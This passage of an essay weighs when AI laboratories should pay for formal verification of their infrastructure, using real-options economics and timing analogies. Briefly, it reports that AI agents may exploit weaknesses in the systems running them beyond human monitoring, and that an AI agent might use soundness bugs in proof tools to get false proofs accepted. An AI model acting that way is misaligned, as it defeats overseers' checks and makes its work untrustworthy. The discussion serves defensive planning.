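Jorgenson's formula leaves out this benefit because it assumes that firms can undo their investments, as *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* points out. A firm can often undo the purchase of a truck by reselling it, but it would find few buyers for a proof about last year's code.

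*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until an investment's benefits are twice its cost. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) developed the approach into a general theory of when firms should invest.

The factor of two depends heavily on the expected trend in a project's value. In an example from McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper, it applies when the value is expected to stay level on average. If the value tends to decline by 5% a year, the required ratio is only 1.2, and at 25% it is 1.04. The option to wait is therefore worth little when an AI component is already losing importance, though a proof about it may not be worth much either.

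A component can lose all its value at once, for example if a laboratory replaces softmax attention with linear attention and no longer needs the old proof. McDonald and Siegel show that a higher chance of this has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In the proof model, a 20% yearly chance of such a loss adds 0.2 × *C*, or $2 million, to the required benefit.

Uncertainty can be a reason to start a project rather than wait. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) separates changes in outside prices, which a firm can observe while it waits, from uncertainty about a project's difficulty, which it can resolve only by starting. Suppose a project costs $1 to begin, after which it is equally likely to be finished or to need another $4, and the finished product is worth $2.80. The firm should begin if it plans to stop when the extra $4 is needed, because its expected profit is then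 0.5 × 2.80 − 1 = $0.40. If it committed to finishing either way, its expected cost would be $3 and it would expect to lose $0.20.

A laboratory can watch AI models improve and their prices change without starting a proof, which favours waiting. But it may not learn how hard its own code is to verify until somebody tries. Donaldson warns that people using a proof assistant never know how close they are to finishing, because one small lemma may need new machinery that affects every theorem that depends on it. A limited first stage can therefore be worth paying for, provided that the laboratory is willing to stop there.

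*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) found that outside uncertainty discourages investment more when a project takes time to build. A firm that only compares expected benefits with costs can invest far too much in such a project.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies considering AI. In the model, a company can deploy a system now, wait a period, or pay for a pilot that brings no immediate profit but builds skills it can use later. Faster AI progress can make deploying now less attractive than waiting if the installed system would benefit little from later improvements. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the skills exceeds the pilot's cost.

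Tewari works for an investment firm, and the paper is mathematical, with no data on how real pilots turned out. Its condition for a pilot still applies quite directly to verification. If a laboratory verifies one small component and learns which specifications it lacks, it can use that knowledge after the component is replaced. It learns much less from a demonstration with tools it will never use again.

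### Bugs, tools and human review

A proof can be useful even if it is never finished or becomes outdated. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) reports interviews with 29 practitioners and researchers, who regarded finding errors as the most important sign of success apart from the guarantee itself. Ten raised costs and benefits as a barrier to adoption, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Twenty-two said that how critical the software is was a key factor in deciding whether to verify it, while only four stressed that proofs are easier to maintain when code changes little.

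Suppose that a full attempt at the $10 million proof also finds bugs worth $4 million to fix, and that each repair of the proof finds bugs in proportion. If the proof's cost halves every year and lead time is negligible, the required benefit falls from $12.4 million to $10.2 million. The drop is about 18% rather than 40% because delay still makes the proof cheaper but doesn't make the bugs more valuable to fix. Bugs that cheaper testing would have found shouldn't count.

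The model also counts the full cost of tools against each component. Developing reusable tools took about nine of the 20 person-years spent on the first seL4 proof. If the same share of a $10 million project is reusable and survives every replacement, each replacement destroys 27.5% of the original investment instead of 50%. The required benefit falls to about $10.2 million, before counting what the tools save on other components. A description of a chip's instructions can also be reused when a component is replaced, until a new chip changes those instructions.

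Proofs might also save labour in human review. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents made 2,087 commits (recorded code changes) in 37 days, and reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. One person could direct the work because a machine checked the proofs, which left that person free to examine definitions and designs, where the errors occurred. When AI produces code that quickly, *b* should include the saving in human review. The paper does not claim the same benefit when code generation is slow or expensive.

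### Large and irreversible harm

The model uses average harm, so a proof that removes a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion loss contributes $20 million a year to *b*. That is more than enough to justify the $10 million proof in the example when lead time is negligible. The 1% is hard to estimate because such losses are too rare to provide much data. A laboratory may want to pay more than the average loss would justify if a single loss would bankrupt it, or if much of the harm would fall on other people.

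Irreversible harm also changes the argument about options. McDonald and Siegel begin with a proposed canal through Everglades National Park. The government can postpone the canal and build it later, but it cannot restore the ecosystem afterward, so the canal's benefits should exceed its costs by a margin. In computing, a laboratory may be unable to undo the effects of running an unverified component. If attackers copy a model's weights, a later proof will not get them back. Paying for a proof is also irreversible, but that loss is limited to the money spent.

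Average coverage can also be misleading. If the component is replaced once a year and each new proof takes two weeks, a valid proof exists 96% of the time, but an attacker may need only one of the unprotected weeks. The laboratory could close the gap by keeping the old version in use until the new proof is ready.

The delay would also make the system slower than it could be. If software speed improves by 27% a year, as in Nvidia's training benchmark, a permanent two-week delay makes the system about 1% slower, and a one-year delay makes it about 21% slower. Many laboratories could probably accept a two-week delay, but not a one-year delay, for a component that protects weights or customers' data.

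### Waiting for a faster computer

Astronomers have studied the same timing problem with computers. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when a scientist with a fixed budget should buy a machine and start a long calculation. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that takes *N* months on today's machine will finish after

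*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18)

months if the scientist waits *s* months first. For small jobs, every delay makes the finish later. For jobs longer than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, the best plan is to wait until a new machine could do the job in 26 months. For example, a 41.2-month calculation should start after a year. It then finishes at month 38, about three months earlier than if it had started at once.

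The proof rule gives the same answer when there are no replacements, discounting or lead time, because it becomes *C*/*b* ≤ 1/*g*, where *C*/*b* is the number of years the proof takes to repay its cost. If proof costs halve every year, 1/*g* is about 17 months, so the laboratory should wait until the proof costs no more than 17 months of benefit. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* applies the reasoning to training AI models. If hardware becomes about 28% more cost-effective each year and nothing else improves, the optimal run lasts 1/0.281 years, or roughly three and a half years.

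The comparison fails in two respects. Gottbrath and colleagues' scientist keeps the same computer until the job is done, whereas a verification team can switch to a better AI model partway through and keep the lemmas it has already proved. Waiting therefore won't make the proof finish earlier, although it may make it cheaper. The second difference is that a proof about a GPU kernel may be obsolete by the next release, while the result of the scientist's calculation stays correct. Frequent replacement can therefore make even a small proof not worth doing, which can't happen in the computing problem.

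Both answers depend on the improvement continuing. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the argument about computers but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. A laboratory that waits for proof costs to halve goes without the proof's protection in the meantime, and it saves nothing if costs don't fall.

### Waiting for a faster starship

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, studied a version in which early starters could waste all their effort. Travellers who leave for a distant star today may arrive after people who left later in faster ships. Kennedy called this the incentive trap, because people who expect faster ships have no reason to leave.

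The website Centauri Dreams quotes the paper's example of Barnard's Star, six light years away. At 150 kilometres a second, the journey takes 12,000 years. If technology doubles the speed every century, travellers who wait 690 years can make the trip in about 100 and arrive after about 790. The earliest possible arrival is after about 782 years, with 638 years of waiting and 144 of travel. Anyone who leaves later than that also arrives later, so there is no longer a reason to wait.

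The optimal date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) used vehicle speeds since 1804 to estimate that top speed doubles every 15 years, not every 100. At that rate, and ignoring relativity, the best plan for the same journey takes about 158 years in total instead of 782. Waiting stops being useful once the journey takes less than 15/ln 2 years, or about 22. Data on the cost of AI-written proofs cover far less than two centuries, so a laboratory should expect large errors in any optimal date it calculates.

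The star remains a suitable destination while the travellers wait, but a software component may stop being worth verifying while a team waits. In other respects, the travellers have the harder choice, because they cannot fit a better engine during the voyage and gain little until they arrive. A verification team can adopt new tools as they appear and may find serious bugs in its first month.

Kennedy also argued that waiting for a breakthrough is irrational, since growth may slow and make an earlier departure better. One reader of Centauri Dreams objected that progress would stop if everyone waited, because people learn to build fast machines by building slow ones first. The proof model has the same weakness, since it assumes that *g* does not depend on what laboratories do. That assumption is fair for the general ability of AI models to write proofs, which many companies are paying to improve,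 but less fair for a formal description of a private chip or an unpublished training framework, which will exist only if someone with access writes it.

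## Is it better to invest now or to wait?

A laboratory that followed the break-even rule would postpone many proofs, mainly because proofs are getting cheaper. But the rule takes that trend as given and leaves out who would write the specifications or train the staff in the meantime. Much of the debate over timing is about those omissions.

### Waiting for cheaper proofs

Anyone who pays for a proof today may also be paying for tools that will soon be out of date. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a blog post with advice for philanthropists, describes current tools as "built for a very different world" from the one its author expects in a year or two. Researchers designed them when proofs took so much work that it made sense to narrow a problem until an algorithm could solve it unaided. If AI agents can soon attempt almost any theorem, there will be less reason to narrow problems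 this way. The post therefore leaves improved model checkers, which automatically search a system's possible states for errors, off its list of things to fund.

However, the price is falling only for the work AI can do. Suppose a $10 million project spends $7 million on writing proofs and $3 million on work whose price stays the same, such as agreeing on the specification with the system's designers. If the price of proof writing halves every year, waiting one year saves $3.5 million. A sixth year of waiting would save only about $0.1 million, because nearly all the remaining cost would be the fixed $3 million. Falling prices are therefore a good reason to delay the proof writing for a year or two, but not the specification.

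### Waiting for designs to settle

A team that began a year-long proof about GLM-5 in February 2026 would have seen the model's developers change its attention design three times by November. Such frequent changes may be a reason to wait until designers settle on an architecture.

But a team that starts next year will probably face the same problem, since designers show little sign of settling on one architecture. The models in Raschka's gallery became more varied during 2026, and AI agents are making it easier to rewrite code. A laboratory that waits avoids repairing the proof during the delay, but the proof it eventually produces will go out of date just as quickly. It would gain more by choosing a component that lasts longer or a kind of proof that a computer can redo. Frequent change is a weak reason to delay and mostly affects which components are worth verifying.

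Similarly, the US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) gives no advice on how engineers should use AI, because its committee could not predict where such a fast-moving technology would plateau. The committee made only general recommendations that it expected to still apply as AI advanced.

### Slowing research down

A laboratory that delays a release until its proof is ready may fall behind its rivals. Broken proofs delayed Amazon's access-control software by up to 14 days, and seL4's users waited ten years for a proof about mixed-criticality scheduling. Verification can also lock in a design too early. A laboratory that had proved its server always computes a transformer exactly as defined could not have adopted DeepSeek's approximate cache without giving up that guarantee.

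Hatfield-Dodds raises a broader version of the competition problem in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think such software can replace general AI systems, because it won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best.

A laboratory can avoid most of the delay by requiring proofs only where they matter. Researchers could run an equivalence checker beside their experiments and treat a failure as a warning, with a proof required only before the code handles customers' data. The laboratory can also choose specifications that forbid a particular harm instead of prescribing a method. For example, "No user's data may reach another user" is compatible with every attention design in Raschka's gallery. Even then, engineers have to route all data access through a component they can verify, which takes work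 and may slow the system.

### Spending the money on testing and ordinary security

Verification competes for money with cheaper ways of preventing harm. Suppose bugs in a component cost a laboratory $10 million a year on average, and $1 million of testing would prevent 80% of that loss. A proof that prevented 95% would be worth $9.5 million a year to a laboratory that did no testing, but only $1.5 million to one that already did this testing.

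Some security advice follows this order. Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (2026) recommends formal methods for companies that run critical infrastructure, but suggests that those without the resources start with memory-safe languages. A language such as Rust prevents many memory errors without anyone having to write a specification.

Hatfield-Dodds would rather people did threat modelling than tried to prove an AI model safe in a formal model of the world. Threat modelling means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't be a problem. His own testing library, Hypothesis, checks properties directly against code without a full specification, and he says about a million developers use it. But he gives no figures for what testing and proof achieve per dollar, and he wants verification to remain part of a varied portfolio. He prefers threat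 modelling to proofs about AI's effects on the world, which is a weaker argument against a proof about a hypervisor.

Mozilla's experience supports spending on bug-finding. According to Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois, which sells verification, finds the number alarming because attackers can use the same models and need only one exploitable bug.

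Whether 423 is alarming depends on how many bugs are left. Engineers can estimate that by comparing two independent searches. If the first finds 400 bugs and the second finds 300, including 240 that the first also found, the first search caught 80% of what the second did. That suggests about 400/0.8 = 500 bugs in total. The two searches together found 460, so about 40 remain.

The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same bugs. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* passes on a third-hand report that when one group of vulnerability sellers finds a new flaw, a dozen others find it within a day or two, using the same models. That overlap could mean that few bugs remain, or only that the groups are all searching in the same places, in which case a different model released next month may turn up bugs they missed.

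Proofs have exposed bugs that extensive testing missed, including a race condition that TensorLean found in FlashAttention-4 and hundreds of bugs in libraries that Google had been fuzzing continuously. These cases show that the two methods find different bugs, but not how much each method costs to prevent a given amount of harm. For a component that nobody has tested thoroughly, testing is very likely the better first investment. A proof becomes more attractive when an attacker will search for bugs the tests missed.

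### Attacks are already happening

Anthropic said it started its October project because of attacks, as AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software and standard defences are no longer sufficient. Galois cites a case in which attackers used Claude and GPT models to try to break into the water infrastructure of the Monterrey area in Mexico, home to more than five million people. Donaldson considers the software that serves language models critical infrastructure too, because businesses, governments and the public now routinely depend on it.

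*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds a threat from the models themselves. AI agents, which start inside the laboratory's own servers, may act in ways that people cannot fully monitor and may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems that run them.

If the models that make proofs cheaper also make attacks cheaper, a laboratory should wait less. In the earlier example with a benefit of $5 million a year, the best delay was about 16 months. If the benefit also doubles every year because attacks get worse, the best delay falls to about eight months.

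Much of the world's exposed software would not benefit quickly, though. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* points out that medical devices need regulatory approval for updates, some operators cannot tolerate downtime, and old equipment often has to work with other vendors' products. A proof about a new version does not help a hospital that cannot install it. The post also notes that some people, including the cryptographer Matthew Green, believe AI will eventually help defenders much more than attackers. Its author accepts that this may happen but thinks it is clearly not true yet.

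An AI laboratory is in a better position than the hospital because it runs its own servers and can update them in days. The threat is therefore a stronger reason to verify a laboratory's software soon than to try to verify everything. But verifying code would not stop an attacker who steals an employee's password or bribes an administrator, so a laboratory with weak access controls should fix those first.

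### Work that money may not speed up later

Even if proofs took no effort to produce next year, somebody would still need a formal description of the chip or programming language being verified. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, an old language for business software. Each vendor's version needs its own description, which makes the work less attractive, and an attempt in the 1990s covered only "40% of COBOL". Frontier AI systems are also extremely concurrent, meaning that many processes run at once. The same article says that researchers lack frameworks even for reasoning about the properties they would want to prove of concurrent systems.

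Buildings and chips are also hard to change later. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that including security features from the outset is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes necessary. Data-centre operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a security feature left out of today's designs could be missing from many buildings. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every two years, and a chipmaker that wants a feature verified has to start well before manufacturing.

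Training people takes time too. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes an international fellowship and an online course of two to three months for working software engineers. Adam Chlipala, one of the researchers behind Fiat Cryptography, replied that he would bet on a single US university research group to produce more very well-trained people than all AI-safety fellowship programmes combined. He runs such a group and invited funders to contact him, so he has a stake in the question. Still, a doctorate, which takes about five years, does teach people to recognise a wrong theorem, and a short course may not.

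The weak point in this argument is that AI may also speed up some of this work. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* calls for a complete formal description of every major programming language, and says that AI offers a chance to produce these descriptions faster than was possible before. Three brothers at a small company wrote a usable description of 81 forms of PTX instruction. If AI can soon write such a description from a manual in a week, there is little reason to rush.

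The replies to the funding post disagree about specifications in the same way. The post's author thinks finding out what existing software should do is an enormous problem, because the answers are scattered across decades of emails, bug reports and tweets. Chlipala expects this to matter little in the long term. His example is control software in a nuclear power plant whose original designers have retired. He thinks AI should redesign the whole plant around the simpler goal of producing electricity safely, although engineers are tempted to reconstruct the requirements of that one program. Another reply says that Linux may be hard to specify, but that a sandbox (a restricted area for running untrusted programs) is easy to specify, because the requirement is that nothing inside it may write to a file outside it.

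The sandbox example is convincing for security, and a laboratory could adopt that specification today. The power-plant example depends on people letting AI replace whole systems, which would take years for reasons unrelated to proof. Work that needs permission or agreement seems hardest to speed up. Only Nvidia can disclose the internal design of its chips, and only a laboratory's managers can decide that a release must wait for a proof. More capable models may not speed up either decision.

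### Influencing designs and learning from failures

Laboratories that start early can build systems that are easier to verify. AWS put all access to customers' data behind one small component because it planned for verification from the start. If a hundred functions already read the data directly, engineers have to find and change every one before they can use the same kind of proof. Keles expects engineers to build future systems around "spikes of verifiable components". If AI agents then write most of the code around those components, the interfaces already in place will matter a good deal.

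Early choices can also be bad ones. Galois complains that the field has dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of the C language, memory and concurrency because each project invented its own, a problem it calls "Formal Babel". A laboratory that builds its software around a 2026 tool could find in 2028 that everyone else has settled on something different. It can limit this risk by writing interfaces and specifications that don't depend on one tool.

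Galois also argues that even an unfinished proof is useful. It promises that its WireGuard project will produce either a proof or an account of what went wrong. There is good evidence that attempting a proof helps find bugs. TensorLean's failed proofs, for example, revealed 38.

But sponsors should be cautious about a project that counts both outcomes as success, because it cannot fail. Mozilla found hundreds of bugs without trying to prove anything, so an attempted proof should get credit only for the bugs that ordinary AI-assisted searches would have missed. Sponsors should ask for a list of missing hardware documents or ambiguous specifications even if the proof succeeds. That list will remain useful for longer than a list of things that current models cannot prove, which may be out of date within months.

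### How experts rank verification

RAND published a study by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving in June 2026 on verification for AI infrastructure. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion page named after the study, the study's question is whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs". This infrastructure includes compilers and servers, and securing it would not make a model's behaviour safe.

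*AI Security Priorities*, published a month later, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Its reasons include the hope that AI coding agents will make verification affordable for components that were previously too expensive to verify. Importance alone doesn't determine when to start, because a laboratory may reasonably postpone an important task that nobody can do yet.

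*Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI reliability and security research, and scored each area's promise out of 25 by multiplying importance by tractability. The experts favoured practical evaluation and monitoring over theoretical work. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities.

Multiplying the two ratings makes the ranking sensitive to progress in AI. An area rated 4 for importance and 2 for tractability has a promise of 8. If better models raise its tractability to 4, its promise doubles to 16, although its importance hasn't changed. The survey appeared in May 2025, before AI-written proofs improved at the end of that year, so the experts' preference for practical work over theory is weak evidence about what they would choose now.

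### What funders and builders are paying for

ARIA has chosen to start now. Through its 2026 call, which funds Keystone, it is seeking verified components that are ready for production. Donaldson quotes the call's reasoning that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* divides the wider programme into tooling and applications. The tooling work covers which systems people can describe formally, and how people and AI can write and review those descriptions together. ARIA is therefore paying for general tools and finished components at the same time.

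Galois plans to measure how well AI performs on verification tasks, improve the tools with AI's help, and then protect critical systems, including AI infrastructure. It also says the field does "not need more isolated proofs" and should first finish shared language descriptions and verified translators. The WireGuard project looks like such an isolated proof, though Galois can defend it as a test of the tools.

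*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* recommends funding people and reusable specifications, and sending engineers to help companies and cities harden their systems. It argues that paying a few San Francisco companies to generate verified replacements for popular open-source programs would be foolish, because AI agents wouldn't know everything users expect those programs to do. This criticism applies less to Anthropic and Theorem, which generated proofs in bulk, but mostly about existing programs, and took the specifications from existing tests.

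Three new companies, Harmonic, SF Tensor and &Truth, are working on methods they can sell to many customers, so they lose little when one customer replaces its code. Fonseca describes how Harmonic's AI agent fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original. SF Tensor is describing Nvidia's PTX, and &Truth plans to use Lean to prove AI-generated software correct.

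These choices would turn out differently depending on how quickly AI improves:

| Choice | If proofs soon become very cheap | If progress stalls |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's verified components | Upkeep is cheap, but ARIA paid a high price for the first proofs | The components still work, but each change takes expensive labour |
| Galois's shared language descriptions | AI can use them for many proofs, unless it could have written them itself | Human experts can still use them |
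| Training and reusable specifications | Trained people check that AI proved the right theorem | Trained people can prove only a small part of what needs proving |
| Start-ups' general tools | Better models may make today's tools obsolete | The tools keep their value, but customers pay more per proof |

The agreement between these organisations that work should begin now is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of them would receive the money and they have close links. RAND funds Galois's WireGuard project. In *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Byron Cook of AWS and Kathleen Fisher, then at RAND, discuss a "great software rewrite". Fisher had earlier run HACMS, the US defence programme that put seL4 on the autonomous helicopter, and became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Her experience is a good reason to take the advice seriously,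 but ARIA and RAND did not reach their views entirely independently.

### RAND's secure data centre

One proposal would prevent churn by keeping the software fixed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility that would run trained models for sensitive work and protect them from the most capable state attackers. Its designers would build only the features the facility needs. They would divide the system into separate areas, connect them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and formally verify the protocols that govern exchanges between areas.

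*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), a slide deck, presents similar choices. The designers repeatedly cut unnecessary steps and features, and settled on fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. They also accepted intermittent service and slow responses.

Fixing the software makes a large difference in the break-even model. Suppose again that a proof costs $10 million, its price halves every year, and each replacement destroys half of it. Suppose also that each update of the proof takes six months. The yearly benefit needed to justify starting now depends on how often the software changes:

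| Average time between replacements | Share of time with a valid proof | Yearly benefit needed to start now |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 14% | About $200 million |
| Two years | 78% | About $13 million |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a laboratory can sometimes get more value from its proofs by changing its release policy than by buying better proof tools.

RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for most other uses. Kimi, GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek changed their model designs every 10 to 20 weeks in 2026, so a data centre whose software changed every two years could miss several generations unless the developers kept producing models for the old software. Fixed software also makes it harder to repair bugs in parts the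 proofs don't cover.

RAND says builders could use proven technology and recommends starting detailed design and prototypes now. That seems reasonable, since most of the protection comes from separation and simplicity, which would still help if some proofs took longer than planned.

### Verifying the slow layers first

A laboratory could begin by verifying components that last for years, such as the hypervisor, cryptographic code and the rules that separate users, without committing to verify everything. AWS has already done this for isolation on some of its servers. These components have short specifications, many services depend on them, and their long life leaves more time to recover the cost of a proof.

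The laboratory gives up protection in the code that changes fastest, including the GPU kernels where TensorLean found its bugs. Separating virtual machines also cannot prevent every leak. If serving software inside one virtual machine sends one user's answer to another user, the hypervisor has still followed its specification. A laboratory that verifies only the slow-changing layers still needs to test the others heavily.

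### Preparing now and generating proofs later

Another laboratory might pay now for specifications, descriptions of its chips and trained staff, and leave most of the proofs until AI can write them cheaply. When it needed a guarantee about a release, it would give its AI agents the code and the specification. Chlipala suggests also regenerating the code itself regularly with the latest methods, which would avoid spending years hardening old programs.

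Work on the proof tools would be useful whichever components survive. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* describes using an AI model to search five popular tools for soundness bugs, which can make a tool accept a false statement. The search found confirmed bugs in Z3, Rocq and two other tools, but not in ACL2. People writing proofs by hand would rarely hit such a bug by accident, but an AI agent that tries millions of steps might find one and use it, whether or not anyone intended that. The post proposes paying rewards for these bugs and funding programs that check the proof tools.

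While it waits, the laboratory has no proof. It may also discover too late that its specifications are wrong, because people often notice a missing case only when they try to prove something. Attempting a small proof every few months would expose some of these mistakes and show whether the AI agents are ready. The strategy would also work badly in an emergency. If agents need a week to prove a fix and attackers can use the bug within a day, the laboratory will have to deploy the fix first and prove it afterwards.

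### Freezing a version for sensitive uses

A laboratory could also keep one verified version for its most sensitive customers while its researchers continue to change everything else. This is RAND's approach on a smaller scale, and it could save proof work. Suppose the research code changes every three months and each change invalidates a random tenth of the proof. A team that updates the proof for every release redoes the equivalent of 80% of it over two years. If the team instead updates once at the end, it redoes about 57% (1 − 0.9⁸), because some parts will have changed more than once. But it then has to do all that work at once, and the verified version gets older until it finishes.

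Customers on the frozen version would give up speed and newer models. That may be acceptable for a hospital's records system, but a team defending a network against attackers who use the latest models may need those models too. The laboratory would also have to maintain two versions of its software and decide which customers should use each one.

Freezing the deployed version does not protect the research servers. These servers hold the newest weights, which attackers probably want most, and run the code that changes most often. A laboratory using this strategy would still need to limit what leaves those servers, for example with a small verified component that controls every outgoing connection and stays the same while researchers change the code behind it.
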